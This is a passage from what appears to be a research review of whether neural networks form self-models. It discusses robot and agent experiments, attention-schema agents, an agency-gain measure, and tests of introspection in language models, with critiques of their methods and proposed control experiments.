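| Obstacle moves 1 m further away | 3 m | 3 m | 6 m |
| Both move forward 1 m | 2 m | 4 m | 6 m |

A state that holds only the distance between the robot and the obstacle has the same value whether the robot moved back or the obstacle moved away, and it doesn't change when both move forward together. The integral controller has the same limitation, since it ends up in the same state whether the motor is weak or there is a headwind. If the distance state counted as a model of the robot's position, so would a car's parking sensor.

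### Does a viewpoint already include a self?

Some philosophers think that perceiving from a viewpoint is already a minimal way of representing oneself. *Vision, Self-Location, and the Phenomenology of the 'Point of View'*, by Schwenkler, defends the Self-Location Thesis, that visual experience can include the perceiver's location even when no part of their body is in view. His opponents, including Perry and John Campbell, hold what he calls the Minimal View. They think "the lamp is to the left" can describe what someone sees, and that "to *my* left" adds something the experience doesn't contain.

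Mitchell's *Self-Locating Content in Visual Experience and the 'Here-Replacement' Account* illustrates the Minimal View with an example. Mitchell tries to lift a piece of furniture, finds it too heavy and puts it down, and then his brother lifts it easily. Heaviness therefore depends on who is lifting. But to explain why Mitchell put the furniture down, it is enough to say that it felt heavy, without adding that it felt heavy *for him*.

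Schwenkler replies with an illusion. Someone who sits still inside a large rotating drum with stripes on its wall first sees the drum turning, but soon seems to be spinning while the drum stands still. In both experiences, a given stripe is first to the right, then straight ahead, then to the left, so they have the same description under the Minimal View, although they are plainly different. Schwenkler concludes that the illusory experience includes the perceiver's own motion.

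In the comments on her post, Musholt suggests that the difference could be in how the person experiences the motion, without the self being part of what they experience. She concedes that she may not have a convincing argument that her opponents must be wrong. Mitchell thinks the hardest cases for the Minimal View are objects that move towards the perceiver, and proposes that the experience represents them as coming *here*, without having to represent "me". Schellenberg (2007) defends a stronger claim than Schwenkler's, that to see an object's real shape or size from one viewpoint, people must represent their own location as the place from which they see and would act. *Self-concernment without self-reference* rejects any such middle level between experience that merely concerns the subject and thoughts that use the concept "I".

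As Mitchell points out, this dispute is about conscious experience, not the information that the visual system processes, so neither side's conclusion carries over directly to a network. But the drum does suggest a good experiment. In a simulator, the experimenter can turn a robot in a still room, or turn the room around a still robot, so that the camera images match frame by frame. A state that encodes the direction of each stripe will take the same values in both runs. If another state differs between the runs, it has information about whether the robot or the room is turning. The robot could get that information from its motor commands or balance sensors. Someone who accepts the Self-Location Thesis may call both states self-representations, but only the second tracks the robot's own motion.

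### Tests for a network

With both the track and the drum, the method is to change either the system or its surroundings while keeping the other fixed. For the robot with a weak leg, the experimenter weakens the left hind motor in one run and softens the ground under that foot in another, by amounts that make the robot stumble about equally. A record of the leg should change only in the first run. If it changes in both, it may just register that the left side is sinking.

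The experimenter can also give the same condition to another agent. For example, a robot with a camera and sound legs can watch a second robot limp. A state that represents weak legs in general might change, but a state that represents the first robot's own leg should stay the same, and so should that robot's gait.

A more drastic version sends the second robot's joint readings to the first robot's controller. A commenter on Musholt's post raised a similar possibility for people, and she replied that in the actual world bodily experience always comes from one's own body. A robot, however, needs only some rewiring to receive readings from another body. A controller that doesn't compare its commands with the readings that follow will go on correcting for the other robot's leg, while one that does could detect that the readings don't respond to its commands.

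If the self-variable is the system's own actions, the experimenter can replace the record of those actions with noise that has the same statistics but no connection with what the system has just done. A recording of the same system from another episode works well, and researchers call this a yoked control. If behaviour stays the same, the network was responding to the signal's overall statistics and not to what it had done.

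### Robots that walk, wiggle and bob

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues at Columbia University take a different approach. They argue that when a robot learns several tasks, the only thing the tasks have in common is the robot itself, so they look for the part of its network that stays the same across tasks and call that part an emergent "self".

Their main robot is simulated, with four legs and eight motors. Its policy is a feedforward network with two hidden layers of 150 units each. The researchers trained the network to walk, wiggle (turn on the spot) and bob (hop up and down), repeating this cycle 50 times. Each phase started with the weights from the previous one and used a new reward. They trained ten such networks from different random seeds and compared them with eight networks trained only to walk, for the same number of phases.

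To find the "self", they ran the policies from successive phases on one shared set of recorded observations, so that any differences had to come from the networks. For each pair of units i and j in a layer, they calculated the cosine similarity of their activations across those observations:

R_ij = (a_i · a_j) / (|a_i| |a_j|)

Here a_i is the list of unit i's activations. They linked two units if R_ij was at least 0.7 or at most −0.7, and treated each set of connected units as a group. They defined the largest group in a layer as the "self" and all the other active units as the "task" part.

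They then measured how much each part changed when the robot learned a new behaviour. Because a unit may take over another's role during training, they first paired each unit in the old policy with a similar one in the new policy. A unit's persistence score is the average of two similarities between the paired units, one for their activations and one for their relationships with the rest of the layer.

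Over 916 switches between behaviours, the "self" changed an average of 16.9 percentage points less than the task part of the same network. In the eight walk-only controls, the two parts were almost equally persistent in the first layer and differed modestly in the second, and the largest group stayed very small. In the ten networks that learned all three behaviours, the largest group grew to about 80 units in the first layer and 30 in the second. The same pattern appeared in a six-legged robot and in a robot arm that learned sequences of tasks such as hammering and closing a window.

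They calculate a p-value of about 10^−5956 for the gap, but warn against taking it literally, because switches within one training run aren't independent. It is more accurate to treat the sample as ten runs. Part of the gap may also come from the method, because a unit in a large group has many near-duplicates, which give the pairing step more chances to find it a close match in the next policy. The controls can't rule this out, because their largest groups were small.

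The researchers also intervened on both parts while the robot learned its next behaviour. First, they froze the weights leading into some of the units. Across 594 matched pairs of runs, robots did a median of 1.6% better with "self" units frozen than with the same number of task units frozen. They also lesioned up to 40 units per layer by resetting their weights to random values of similar size. Across 504 pairs, lesioning the "self" did more harm, by a median of 0.6% and a mean of 2.6%. When they repeatedly resampled the data, the freezing effect went in the predicted direction 92.7% of the time and the lesion effect 91.3%. Both figures rose above 99% when the researchers ranked scores within each type of switch.

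These effects are small, and the freezing result is close to what we would expect from the definition of persistence, since units that barely change between behaviours should lose little if their weights can't change. The lesion result is more informative, because it suggests that the stable group does something useful for several behaviours. But information about gravity would also be useful for all three, and gravity is part of the world rather than the self.

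### What else the tasks had in common

In every phase of this experiment, the quadruped moved on the same flat floor, with the same gravity, friction and sensors, so the premise that only the robot is common to every task is false here. Only the reward changed, and all three rewards penalised abrupt changes in the motor commands. The stable group could therefore encode the body, the floor, gravity, or a general way of processing sensor readings.

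Jhunjhunwala and colleagues kept the physics at its default settings so that nobody could attribute the result to a finely tuned environment. That is reasonable, but it answers a different objection. The arm experiments vary the world more, because the arm handles different objects, but the researchers don't report changing gravity or the arm itself.

The quadruped's policy also has no memory, so the "self" can carry no more information about the current body than one set of sensor readings contains.

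A better experiment would train the robots in two further ways. One set would keep the same body while gravity, friction and the slope of the floor changed between phases. The other would keep the same world while leg lengths and motor strengths changed. The stable group should then behave differently depending on what it encodes:

| What the stable group encodes | World changes, body fixed | Body changes, world fixed |
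|---|---|---|
| The body | Stays stable | Reorganises |
| The world | Reorganises | Stays stable |
| General processing of sensor readings | Stays stable | Stays stable |
| The relation between body and world | Reorganises | Reorganises |

The two kinds of change would have to be about equally disruptive. The experimenter could check this by measuring how far each lowers the score of a policy that hasn't adapted. The robot must also be able to tell the changes apart. Raising gravity by a quarter and cutting motor strength by a fifth both reduce the ratio of leg strength to body weight to four-fifths of normal, so the robot couldn't distinguish them by standing still. It could do so by hopping, because of the two, only gravity affects how fast it falls.

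Even the result in the first row could come from tacit fit, since retraining could fit the weights to each new body. To decide whether the group is part of a self-model, the experimenter should train a policy with memory on many combinations of bodies and worlds, then freeze its weights. If the group carries information about the leg, its activity should change when the leg weakens but not when the floor softens. Setting that activity to its weak-leg value in a robot with healthy legs should then make the robot push off unevenly.

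### Agents that check an echo of their own messages

Separating the self from the world is easier when the self-variable is a single symbol. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of agents with recurrent memory to play a ten-step cooperative game. Each agent has a private state, a number from 0 to 2, that it sees only at the first step. At every step it must choose one action that depends on its own number and another that depends on its partner's. It can also send one of six symbols or stay silent, and speaking slightly reduces its reward.

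The agents developed their own code for the numbers. Wu and Xiao call the symbols indexical because they mainly carry information about the sender. But each message arrives on a channel that identifies its sender, so the symbol doesn't have to. The messages concern the sender without naming it, as "It is raining" concerns Z-land when said there.

The agents' response to an echo is a better candidate for a self-model. One step after sending a message, an agent receives a copy of it, but a quarter of the time noise replaces the symbol with a random one. The reward does not directly depend on the echo. Agents were on average 11.8 percentage points more likely to speak after a corrupted echo than after a correct one. The difference was positive in all ten training runs, although in two the agents hardly ever responded. Agents trained without an echo communicated almost as well but showed no such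 response.

That comparison leaves open whether any extra line of symbols would have had the same effect. Wu and Xiao therefore trained agents with other kinds of feedback, including a yoked line that carried the agent's own symbol from another episode. They then forced a mismatch in one symbol and measured how much more likely the agent was to speak at the next step:

| Feedback during training | Training runs | Mismatch in the agent's own symbol | Mismatch in its partner's symbol |
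|---|---|---|---|
| Echo of its own message | 10 | +23.1 points | −0.1 |
| None | 10 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Its own message from another episode | 10 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both agents' messages, unlabelled and in random order | 5 | +23.5 | +7.0 |

The yoked agents received the same symbols in the same proportions and learned to ignore them, so agents don't respond to just any feedback line that carries symbols. But any good learner would ignore the yoked line, because it was useless for the game. The unlabelled feedback is a stronger control. Nothing in the input marked which message was the agent's own, yet a mismatch in its own symbol had over three times the effect of a mismatch in its partner's. The agents had learned to tell the two apart, though not perfectly.

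The agent would need information about itself even if, as a sceptic could say, it is detecting a noisy channel, which is a fact about the world. A random symbol looks like any other symbol, so the agent can identify it as noise only by comparing it with something derived from its own state.

It is less clear what the agent compares the echo with. A linear probe of the agent's memory identified the symbol the agent had chosen with 100% accuracy, but identified the symbol transmitted after noise was added with only 74.7% accuracy. Wu and Xiao treat this as evidence that the memory holds an intention, but the result is nearly guaranteed because the network uses a linear layer to compute its choice from that same memory, before the noise is added.

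In a more informative intervention, the experimenters forced the agent to transmit a symbol it had not chosen. The effect on speaking was the same as when they corrupted the echo of a correct transmission (14.1 points in both cases). The agent therefore compares the echo with the message it selected, not with the one it sent. The self-variable is the agent's choice of message, which is narrower than a record of its actions.

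The response is not a fixed reflex either. With a forced mismatch at the first, second and third of three successive steps, speaking rose by 36.0, 16.2 and 2.6 points. The benefit of a correction to the partner also fell, from 25.0 points of accuracy to 7.9 and then 1.1. In another version of the game, an agent's private number could change partway through. When it changed and a mismatch followed, agents almost always sent the symbol for the new number rather than repeating the old message or copying the one that came back. This result comes from the four of five runs in which the three options could be told apart. It suggests that the agent may work out what it would say now, without keeping a lasting record of what it chose before.

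Wu and Xiao distinguish their agents from a thermostat, which also compares a reading with a target, because a person sets the thermostat's target. The agents learned theirs, and no two training runs produced the same code. This supports calling the mechanism implicit, but the case for calling it a self-model depends on the unlabelled feedback and the forced transmissions.

These interventions change symbols, not the activations that hold the agent's choice. A direct test would replace those activations with ones from an episode in which the agent chose a different symbol, then send back a correct echo. If the agent checks the echo against these activations, it should treat the correct echo as a mistake and speak again.

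## Two small networks assessed against every criterion

Few experiments test a network's behaviour, look inside the same network for the information that behaviour requires, and intervene on that information. Two experiments come close, and their networks are small enough to follow in detail. One studies the ball-tracking agent of Piefke and colleagues, and the other studies a recurrent network that learns to predict a signal it partly controls.

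### A marker that the agent moves freely

The claim about the ball-tracking agent is that training turned a spare marker into a record of where the agent's attention window is, and that the agent uses this record to steer the window.

The ball is one black pixel that falls through a 10-by-10 grid. It moves diagonally until it is above its landing column and then drops straight down. At every step, random noise turns about half of the pixels black, except inside a 3-by-3 window that starts on the ball. The agent gains 0.5 points for each step the ball is in the window and loses 0.5 for each step it is outside. At the end, the agent gains 2 points if its paddle catches the ball and loses 2 if it misses.

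The marker is a black square of the same size on a second grid, which the agent also receives as input. It starts in the same place as the window and has the same three moves: down, down-left and down-right. The agent is a feedforward network with no memory of earlier steps, so the marker is the obvious place to store information for later steps.

The highest possible tracking reward is 4, which means eight scored steps, so the rewards convert directly into steps and catches:

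| Condition | Tracking reward | Steps with the ball in the window (of 8) | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker intact | 3.74 | 7.7 | 93% |
| Marker's moves randomised | 0.93 | 4.9 | 49% |
| Marker removed after training | −0.82 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Agent trained without a marker | −0.39 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Marker always copies the window | 3.73 | 7.7 | 94% |

Removing the marker reduced reward the most, but it also gave the agent an input it had never seen in training. Randomising the marker's moves is a fairer test because the second grid still looks normal. Reward also fell sharply in that test, which shows that the agent relies on the marker.

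The version in which the marker always copies the window comes from *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021). The five agents trained with the marker averaged about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking. Agents without it reached only about 0.4, even though they could remember every earlier frame and the noise-free patch in the picture showed the window's position.

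A marker that always copies the window is an explicit self-model. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) built another by training a component to predict the output of the agent's own attention. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* used a similar design and assigned 5% of the training objective to that prediction.

Piefke and colleagues' agent is harder to classify. They supplied the marker and chose its size, starting point and moves, but no reward depended on where it went. They therefore designed a place to record information without designing what would be recorded there. They acknowledge this limitation and propose repeating the experiment with an unstructured resource.

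### What the marker records

A separate network, given only the marker, identified the window's position among 64 possibilities 61% of the time (chance is 1.6%), compared with 40% when the marker moved at random. The agent's choices therefore account for about 20 percentage points of the accuracy.

The marker also gives the agent more information about where the window is. A decoder located the window 60% of the time from the noisy picture alone and 81% of the time from the picture and marker together. The decoders had the same architecture as the agent's network, so a network of this kind could extract the location from its input with that accuracy. Nobody probed the agent's activations to check whether it does.

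The marker might instead be a record of the ball. The ball is inside the window for 7.7 of the 8 steps, so anything that predicts the ball's column also narrows down the window's column. An agent without memory would benefit from storing information about the ball, such as which way it is moving. Wilterson and Graziano's marker doesn't have this problem, because it copies the window whether or not the ball is inside.

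An experimenter could tell the two apart by shifting the window sideways mid-game while the ball continues on its path. If the marker's later moves depend on the window's new position, the marker records something about the window. If they depend only on the ball, the marker is part of a model of the world.

Randomising the marker isn't a false-value test either, because it supplies no particular false position. To run such a test, the experimenter could replace the marker's position with one from another game in which the window was further left. If the agent uses the marker as a record of the window's position, it should then steer too far to the right. The replacement has to come from a real game because the marker doesn't simply copy the window, so a marker moved one column left may not represent a window one column further left.

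### When the agent no longer needs the marker

The agent needs the marker most when it can't see where its window is. The window normally shows one black pixel, the ball, and eight grey ones, but noise can produce other patches that look the same. At 50% noise, a random 3-by-3 patch has exactly one black pixel with a probability of 9 × 0.5⁹, or 1.8%. With 63 other possible positions, that makes about one lookalike per step. At 25% noise the probability is 9 × 0.25 × 0.75⁸, or 22.5%, which makes about 14. At 100% noise everything outside the window is black, so there are no lookalikes. (The true numbers at 25% and 50% are somewhat higher, because patches that overlap the window share some of its clean pixels.)

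The results roughly fit this calculation. The marker helped the agent with 25% noise most in locating the window. That agent also took the most rounds to train (11,486, compared with 5,797 at 50% noise and 222 at 100%). However, randomising the marker's moves reduced reward the most at 50% noise, not 25%.

Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent per noise level, so this mismatch may just reflect how these two agents happened to learn. Their confidence interval for the tracking reward, 3.70 to 3.79, has the same limitation because it covers variation between games played by one agent, not between separately trained agents.

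At 100% noise, randomising the marker's moves hardly affected the reward, but the marker still predicted the window's column better than random moves did, and only slightly less well than at 50% noise. This is possibly because the same network layers choose the moves of both the window and the marker, so the two may move alike even when this serves no purpose. Some of the 20-point advantage at 50% noise could have the same cause.

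| Criterion | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes when only the window's position changes | Untested | Nobody moved the window during a game |
| The marker carries information about the window | Met | 61%, against 40% for random moves |
| The agent uses the marker | Met at 50% noise, barely at 100% | At 50% noise, random moves cut tracking from 3.74 to 0.93 |
| A false marker position causes the matching error | Untested | Random moves supply no chosen false value |
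| The marker records the window and not the ball | Untested | The two are nearly always together |
| Nobody designed or trained for the record | Partly met | No reward depends on the marker, but designers supplied it |

### A network that predicts a signal it partly controls

Ye (2026) argues in *From Prediction to Self* that a network can use its own action to make predictions without holding a readable record of having acted. Ye calls this the encoding gap.

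The network has a recurrent state of 192 numbers that never resets. It receives four signals, each made of two waves plus a little noise, and predicts their next values. It also produces an action, a single number a, and 2a is added to the first signal. To predict that signal well, the network has to account for its own action.

Ye measures this with two predictors. Both receive the recurrent state, but only one also receives the action. Agency gain is the difference between their squared errors:

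A = Err_world − Err_self

Err_world is the error of the predictor without the action, and Err_self is the error of the predictor with it. Ye often divides the gain by Err_world and calls the result the prediction gap. In the final version of the network, the gap was about 81%.

To test whether it matters that the network produces its own actions, Ye built a matched-noise control, in which random noise replaces those actions. The noise has the same average, spread and tendency for each value to resemble the last. When Ye disconnected the action from the signal for 2,000 steps, the network that had produced its own actions recovered 74.8% of its original accuracy, and the control recovered 57.2%.

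The control doesn't account for one difference between the action and the noise. The network computes its action directly from its recurrent state, so anything that reads the state can also compute the action. The noise comes from outside, and the state predicts it much less accurately.

### What agency gain measures

Agency gain sounds like a measure of self-knowledge, but a short calculation shows that it can be large without any. Suppose both predictors forecast the rest of the signal equally well, with an error of e. The predictor with the action can add exactly 2a. The other has to guess a from the recurrent state, so its error is larger by 2² times the variance of a that the state leaves unexplained:

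A = 4 · Var(a | state)

If the action is +1 or −1 at random, this variance is 1 and the gain is 4. With e = 0.1, the errors are 4.1 and 0.1, which gives a prediction gap of 98%. The network needs no record of its own actions to produce this gap, because the experimenter gives the action to one predictor but not the other.

*Agency emerges from asymmetric access to motor information* proposes almost the same index. Its supplement, *Appendix A. Mathematical closure of agency definability*, proves that the index averages zero when both predictors have the same information, and is positive when only one receives the motor command and that predictor assumes roughly the right delay. The preprint presents this result as an account of how agency arises, but it is also a reason not to treat a positive value as a discovery about a trained network.

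Ye's results fit the formula. The gap was 98.8% when actions were random, before the network had learned to choose them, and it was lower afterwards. Two methods that trained the action policy by gradient settled on a nearly constant action, and their gaps were −4.9% and 0.4%. A constant action has no variance, so telling a predictor the action gives it no advantage. A third method tried four candidate actions at each step and performed the one on which the two predictors disagreed most. Its gap averaged 84.1%.

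Ye replies that the two predictors only create an opportunity to use the action, and offers a further test of whether the network depends on it. The test replaces the action given to the predictor with zero, while the real action still affects the signal, and measures how many times larger the error becomes. In the simple case above, this ratio is about 1 + 4 · mean(a²)/e, so it mostly reflects how large the actions are. After training, the error grew 17-fold. It didn't grow before the policy had learned, but Ye explains that the actions during that test were close to zero. The largest increase, 141-fold, came from a policy locked on a constant action, and Ye dismisses it as an artefact. The test shows that the predictor uses the action it receives, but not that the network's recurrent state contains a record of the action.

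A high agency gain also doesn't mean that the network acts on the information. Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, rebuilt the pair of predictors in an agent that could choose a comfortable but harmful action. One version could make lasting changes to its preferences after harm it had caused itself, and another could not. Over 40 training runs, their agency gains were nearly identical (0.828 and 0.825, on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Once Han cleared the agents' memory of past episodes, the first version always avoided the harmful action and the second never did.

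That difference is unsurprising, since the second version had nowhere to keep what it had learned. Han also built a control whose agency gain was at chance but which still had its episodes in memory, and it avoided the harm every time. A high agency gain was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding harm.

### The encoding gap

To look for a readable record, Ye alternated periods of action and quiet and sorted the steps into three classes: acting, stopped within the last 50 steps, and quiet for longer. Ye then trained the recurrent network with an extra objective to encode these classes. A linear probe identified only 12.3% of the steps in the 50-step window after an action.

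Ye next added one input, a fading trace of recent action:

τ(t) = 0.95 · τ(t − 1) + 0.05 · |a(t)|

With this trace, the probe identified 56.5% of those steps. Ye concludes that the network needs a dedicated channel, similar to the body's sense of movement, to turn implicit knowledge of its actions into an explicit record.

But the new input itself contains this information. When the action stops, the trace shrinks by 5% at each step, falling to 60% of its starting value after 10 steps and about 8% after 50. A rule that checks whether the trace is falling and still above 8% would identify nearly the whole window without any recurrent network. Ye doesn't report the obvious control, a probe trained on the trace alone.

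The same problem affects a later test with words. Ye showed the network phrases such as "i moved" just after it acted and "the world changed" during long quiet periods. A probe distinguished the two kinds of period with 80.1% balanced accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the control. The experimenter had paired the phrases with the periods, and the trace already separated those periods.

The low score without the trace is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ye infers that the information is absent because a non-linear probe did even worse, at 1.4%, but that probe had collapsed into giving the most common answer, so its score is little evidence about the network. The training method could also have caused the low score. Ye's general protocol updates the recurrent state without passing errors back through time, which gives a network little help in learning what to store for use dozens of steps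 later.

More importantly, the two halves of the encoding gap concern different variables. The network uses its current action to make predictions, but the record it lacks is of an action that has ended. In most of these experiments an action affects the signal immediately, so remembering it after it ends does little to improve predictions. The missing record therefore doesn't show that the network fails to represent something it uses. A fairer experiment would delay the effect of each action by, say, 30 steps and train the recurrent weights on prediction alone. The network would then need a record of past actions, and a probe could show whether it had formed one.

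### Retention after training

In an experiment without the trace, Ye used an extra objective to train two networks to encode whether they were currently acting. The network that produced its own actions reached 95.3% accuracy, and the matched-noise control reached 91.9%. Ye then removed the objective and ran both for another 5,000 steps. The first network's accuracy stayed at 94.9%, while the control's fell to 53.9%, close to guessing. Ye concludes that a self-representation survives only when it is useful for prediction.

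However, Ye had also frozen all the weights. An objective affects a network only by changing its weights, so removing it from a frozen network has no effect. The control's accuracy therefore can't have fallen because the network stopped maintaining an encoding it no longer needed. The control's classifier may have been adjusting to slow changes in the signal during training, which it could no longer do once its weights were frozen. A new probe trained on the later activations would show whether the information had disappeared or only changed form.

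Another problem is that the control may well have had a use for the encoding. In Ye's description, the noise replaces the source of the action but still affects the signal, so knowing about the noise should improve the control's predictions too.

### Was anything here implicit?

In several stages, including those that measured agency gain and the recovery after disconnection, the recurrent weights were random and frozen, and only the layers that read the state were trained. Ye acknowledges that training did not create the information in the state during the measurement stage. In the stages that trained the recurrent weights, an extra objective trained the network to encode its own activity. Ye's experiments therefore never test whether training on prediction alone would lead a recurrent network to form a record of its actions. Any record that the extra objective produced is explicit in the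 sense used here.

Most of the tables also come from a single training run; only the comparison of action policies was repeated, over five runs. Other results suggest that this matters. When the network learned to predict and act at the same time, the probe identified between 21.5% and 60.5% of just-stopped steps, depending on the learning rate. When it learned to predict first, the probe identified 66.3%. In an earlier version of *From Prediction to Self* (2026), Ye called this order one of four necessary conditions. The later version calls the conditions sufficient and the order the most reliable route. This is more cautious, but a single run is still weak evidence for it.

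| Criterion | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes when only the self-variable changes | Untested | Ye measured predictions, not choices of action |
| The state carries information about the current action | Met after training for it | 95.3%, or 70% without the extra objective |
| The state carries information about an action that has ended | Unmet without the trace | 12.3%, rising to 56.5% when the trace supplies it |
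| The network uses its action | Met in prediction | Error grows 17-fold without the action input |
| The network uses a record in its recurrent state | Untested | Nobody altered such a record |
| Nobody designed or trained for the record | Unmet | An extra objective trained the encoding |

### Readable in one place and used in another

The ball-tracking agent at full noise has a readable record that it hardly uses. This is common in larger networks and in brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites research on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised the object. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, in language models, many of the features a probe relied on had little influence on whether the model answered "true"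 or "false".

Ye's network is a poor example of the reverse, because the action it uses is not the one it fails to record. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives a better example. Huang and Chang trained a network to count shapes in pictures. It keeps separate activations for each patch of the picture, plus a summary from which it produces its answer. They took the activations for one shape from a picture with two shapes and copied them into the same place in a picture that contained only that shape. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, although probes read the count poorly from such patches. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations had no effect.

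Checking the criteria separately can therefore be misleading. A researcher who probed the final layers and intervened on the middle ones would find the count both readable and used, even though no single set of patch activations was both. Copying a patch also copies everything else it contains, so the intervention alone doesn't prove that the count caused the change. Copying one patch from a picture with three shapes into a version with one shape raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

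Interventions can mislead in the other direction when they target the wrong place. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but deleting that information had almost no effect. Blocking the single link through which a closing bracket retrieves information from its opening partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a random link. Intervening on the calculation that sets up this link showed that the directions carrying depth and distance contributed to it, so the networks did use depth even though deleting it had little effect.

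The ball-tracking agent is the stronger case on this point. Piefke and colleagues read and disrupted the same marker, and at 50% noise it was informative and the agent needed it. In Ye's network, the predictor receives the action through a separate input, so it can use the action even if the recurrent state contains no record of it. When Ye removed the trace that had made past actions readable, the prediction gap went from 80.7% to 81.1%.

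## Language models and the difference between self-knowledge and textual clues

Researchers can ask a language model about itself, which they can't do with the ball-tracking agent or Ye's network, but the answers are poor evidence on their own. Training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, so a model can write a convincing description of an inner state it doesn't have. It can also repeat descriptions of language models from that text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself transformer-based, after the standard design for language models, because it learned the phrase in training, without examining its own design.

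A language model can often answer questions about itself using clues in the input. Hard questions usually look hard, so a model can predict its own failure from the wording. It can also reread what it has just written. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) discusses a model that describes the process behind its own "creative" writing, and argues that this is not valid introspection. Human writers have described how they work so often that a model could produce such an account without any access to its own processing.

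Researchers disagree about introspection in people as well. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some connect it closely with consciousness and others consider it an elaborate illusion. Experiments on language models can address the narrower question of whether a model's report about an internal state depends on that state.

### Privileged access and second-order representation

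Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that evidence of introspection must meet two conditions. Privileged access means the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. Second-order representation means the report comes from an internal state that represents something about another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess".

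In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They had models reason about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A model might infer a high temperature from its own erratic text, but so could anyone else who read it. The models seemed to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this one.

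Privileged access doesn't imply second-order representation, because everything a network does depends on its internal states. When a model classifies a film review as favourable, it uses activations that represent the review's tone, but it doesn't have to represent those activations. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and found that a model did this better than another model that had the same information about it. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may run through the task internally and report the result. That would give it an advantage over the other model without requiring any state that describes its own processing.

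Singh and colleagues also discuss a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule could be very accurate, and its output would depend on something that isn't in the input, but they deny that it monitors the activations as such. This case is less clear than they suggest. If the rule stores the size in a separate state that can be wrong, that state meets Harding's three criteria for representing the size. An experimenter could test for such a state by trying to change it alone. If the model then reported an alteration that never happened, while the rest of its processing stayed the same, the report would come from a separate record of the activations.

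A system can have a self-model without being capable of introspection in this strong sense. A robot, for example, can use a record of its weak leg without reporting anything. A language model that fails a test of introspection may therefore still have another kind of self-model.

### Labels that the input gives away

Some researchers had claimed that models could read out their own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues used short first-person sentences, such as one in which a parent tells a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". They measured the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a chosen direction and labelled each sentence by whether the result was high or low. In a separate run, they showed the model some labelled sentences, and it predicted the labels of new ones with accuracy well above chance.

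Singh and colleagues took one direction from a probe that detects ethical violations, so the labels largely matched whether the sentence described something wrong. A model could learn that by reading the sentences. The researchers then retrained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, which gave an arbitrary direction. Labels from this direction still came from the model's activations, but no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

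Ji-An and colleagues had also based labels on the direction along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these labels from the input alone, using the numbers that represent each word before the network processes it in context. Given as many examples as the model, the classifiers matched or beat it.

They found the same problem in a test by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model is given text that contradicts what it learned in training, such as a statement that the capital of France is Rome. The test measures how strongly each answer registers in the model's layers and sorts the results into three levels, and the model has to predict the level. Two models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 48% to 57% of the time and were more accurate than the models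 in every comparison.

That comparison is a little unfair, since the classifiers could learn from as many as 450 examples and the models had 30. It shows that the input contains the answer, but not that the models found it there. The test with shuffled labels is also limited, because a model might have access to some of its activations but not along an arbitrary direction. Singh and colleagues therefore conclude only that these tests don't establish privileged access.

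### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, got around the problem by changing a model's activations and leaving the text alone. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials he added the pattern:

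h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the pattern, and α sets the strength. The text is identical with and without the injection, so a model that tells the two cases apart must be using something other than the text. A strong injection can also make a model start writing about bread, and the model could then detect the repeated topic by rereading its output. Lindsey therefore emphasises responses that report an injected thought before they mention the concept.

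Claude Opus 4.1, a leading Anthropic model in 2025, detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. Opus 4 did about as well, and some other Claude models succeeded less often. Without an injection, the released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, but that is far below Opus 4.1's success rate.

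Injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The injection might also push the model to write about bread, and claiming to detect a thought might be the easiest way to start. He therefore told the model that if it detected nothing, it could discuss a concept of its choice. The detection rate over 50 trials was still 18%.

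Other results suggest that the model may detect the disturbance rather than the concept. Random patterns also produced claims of an injected thought, though only at high strength and in 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept patterns, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. The words the models named on these trials included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern.

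Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend causally, through an internal route, on the state it describes, and to come from a representation of that state. He has only indirect evidence that models meet the last requirement. If the injected thought is "bread", the model has to turn a tendency towards "bread" into a judgement that something is odd before it can report the injection. Lindsey infers that some internal state must represent the oddity, but he doesn't identify that state.

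### Detection without identification

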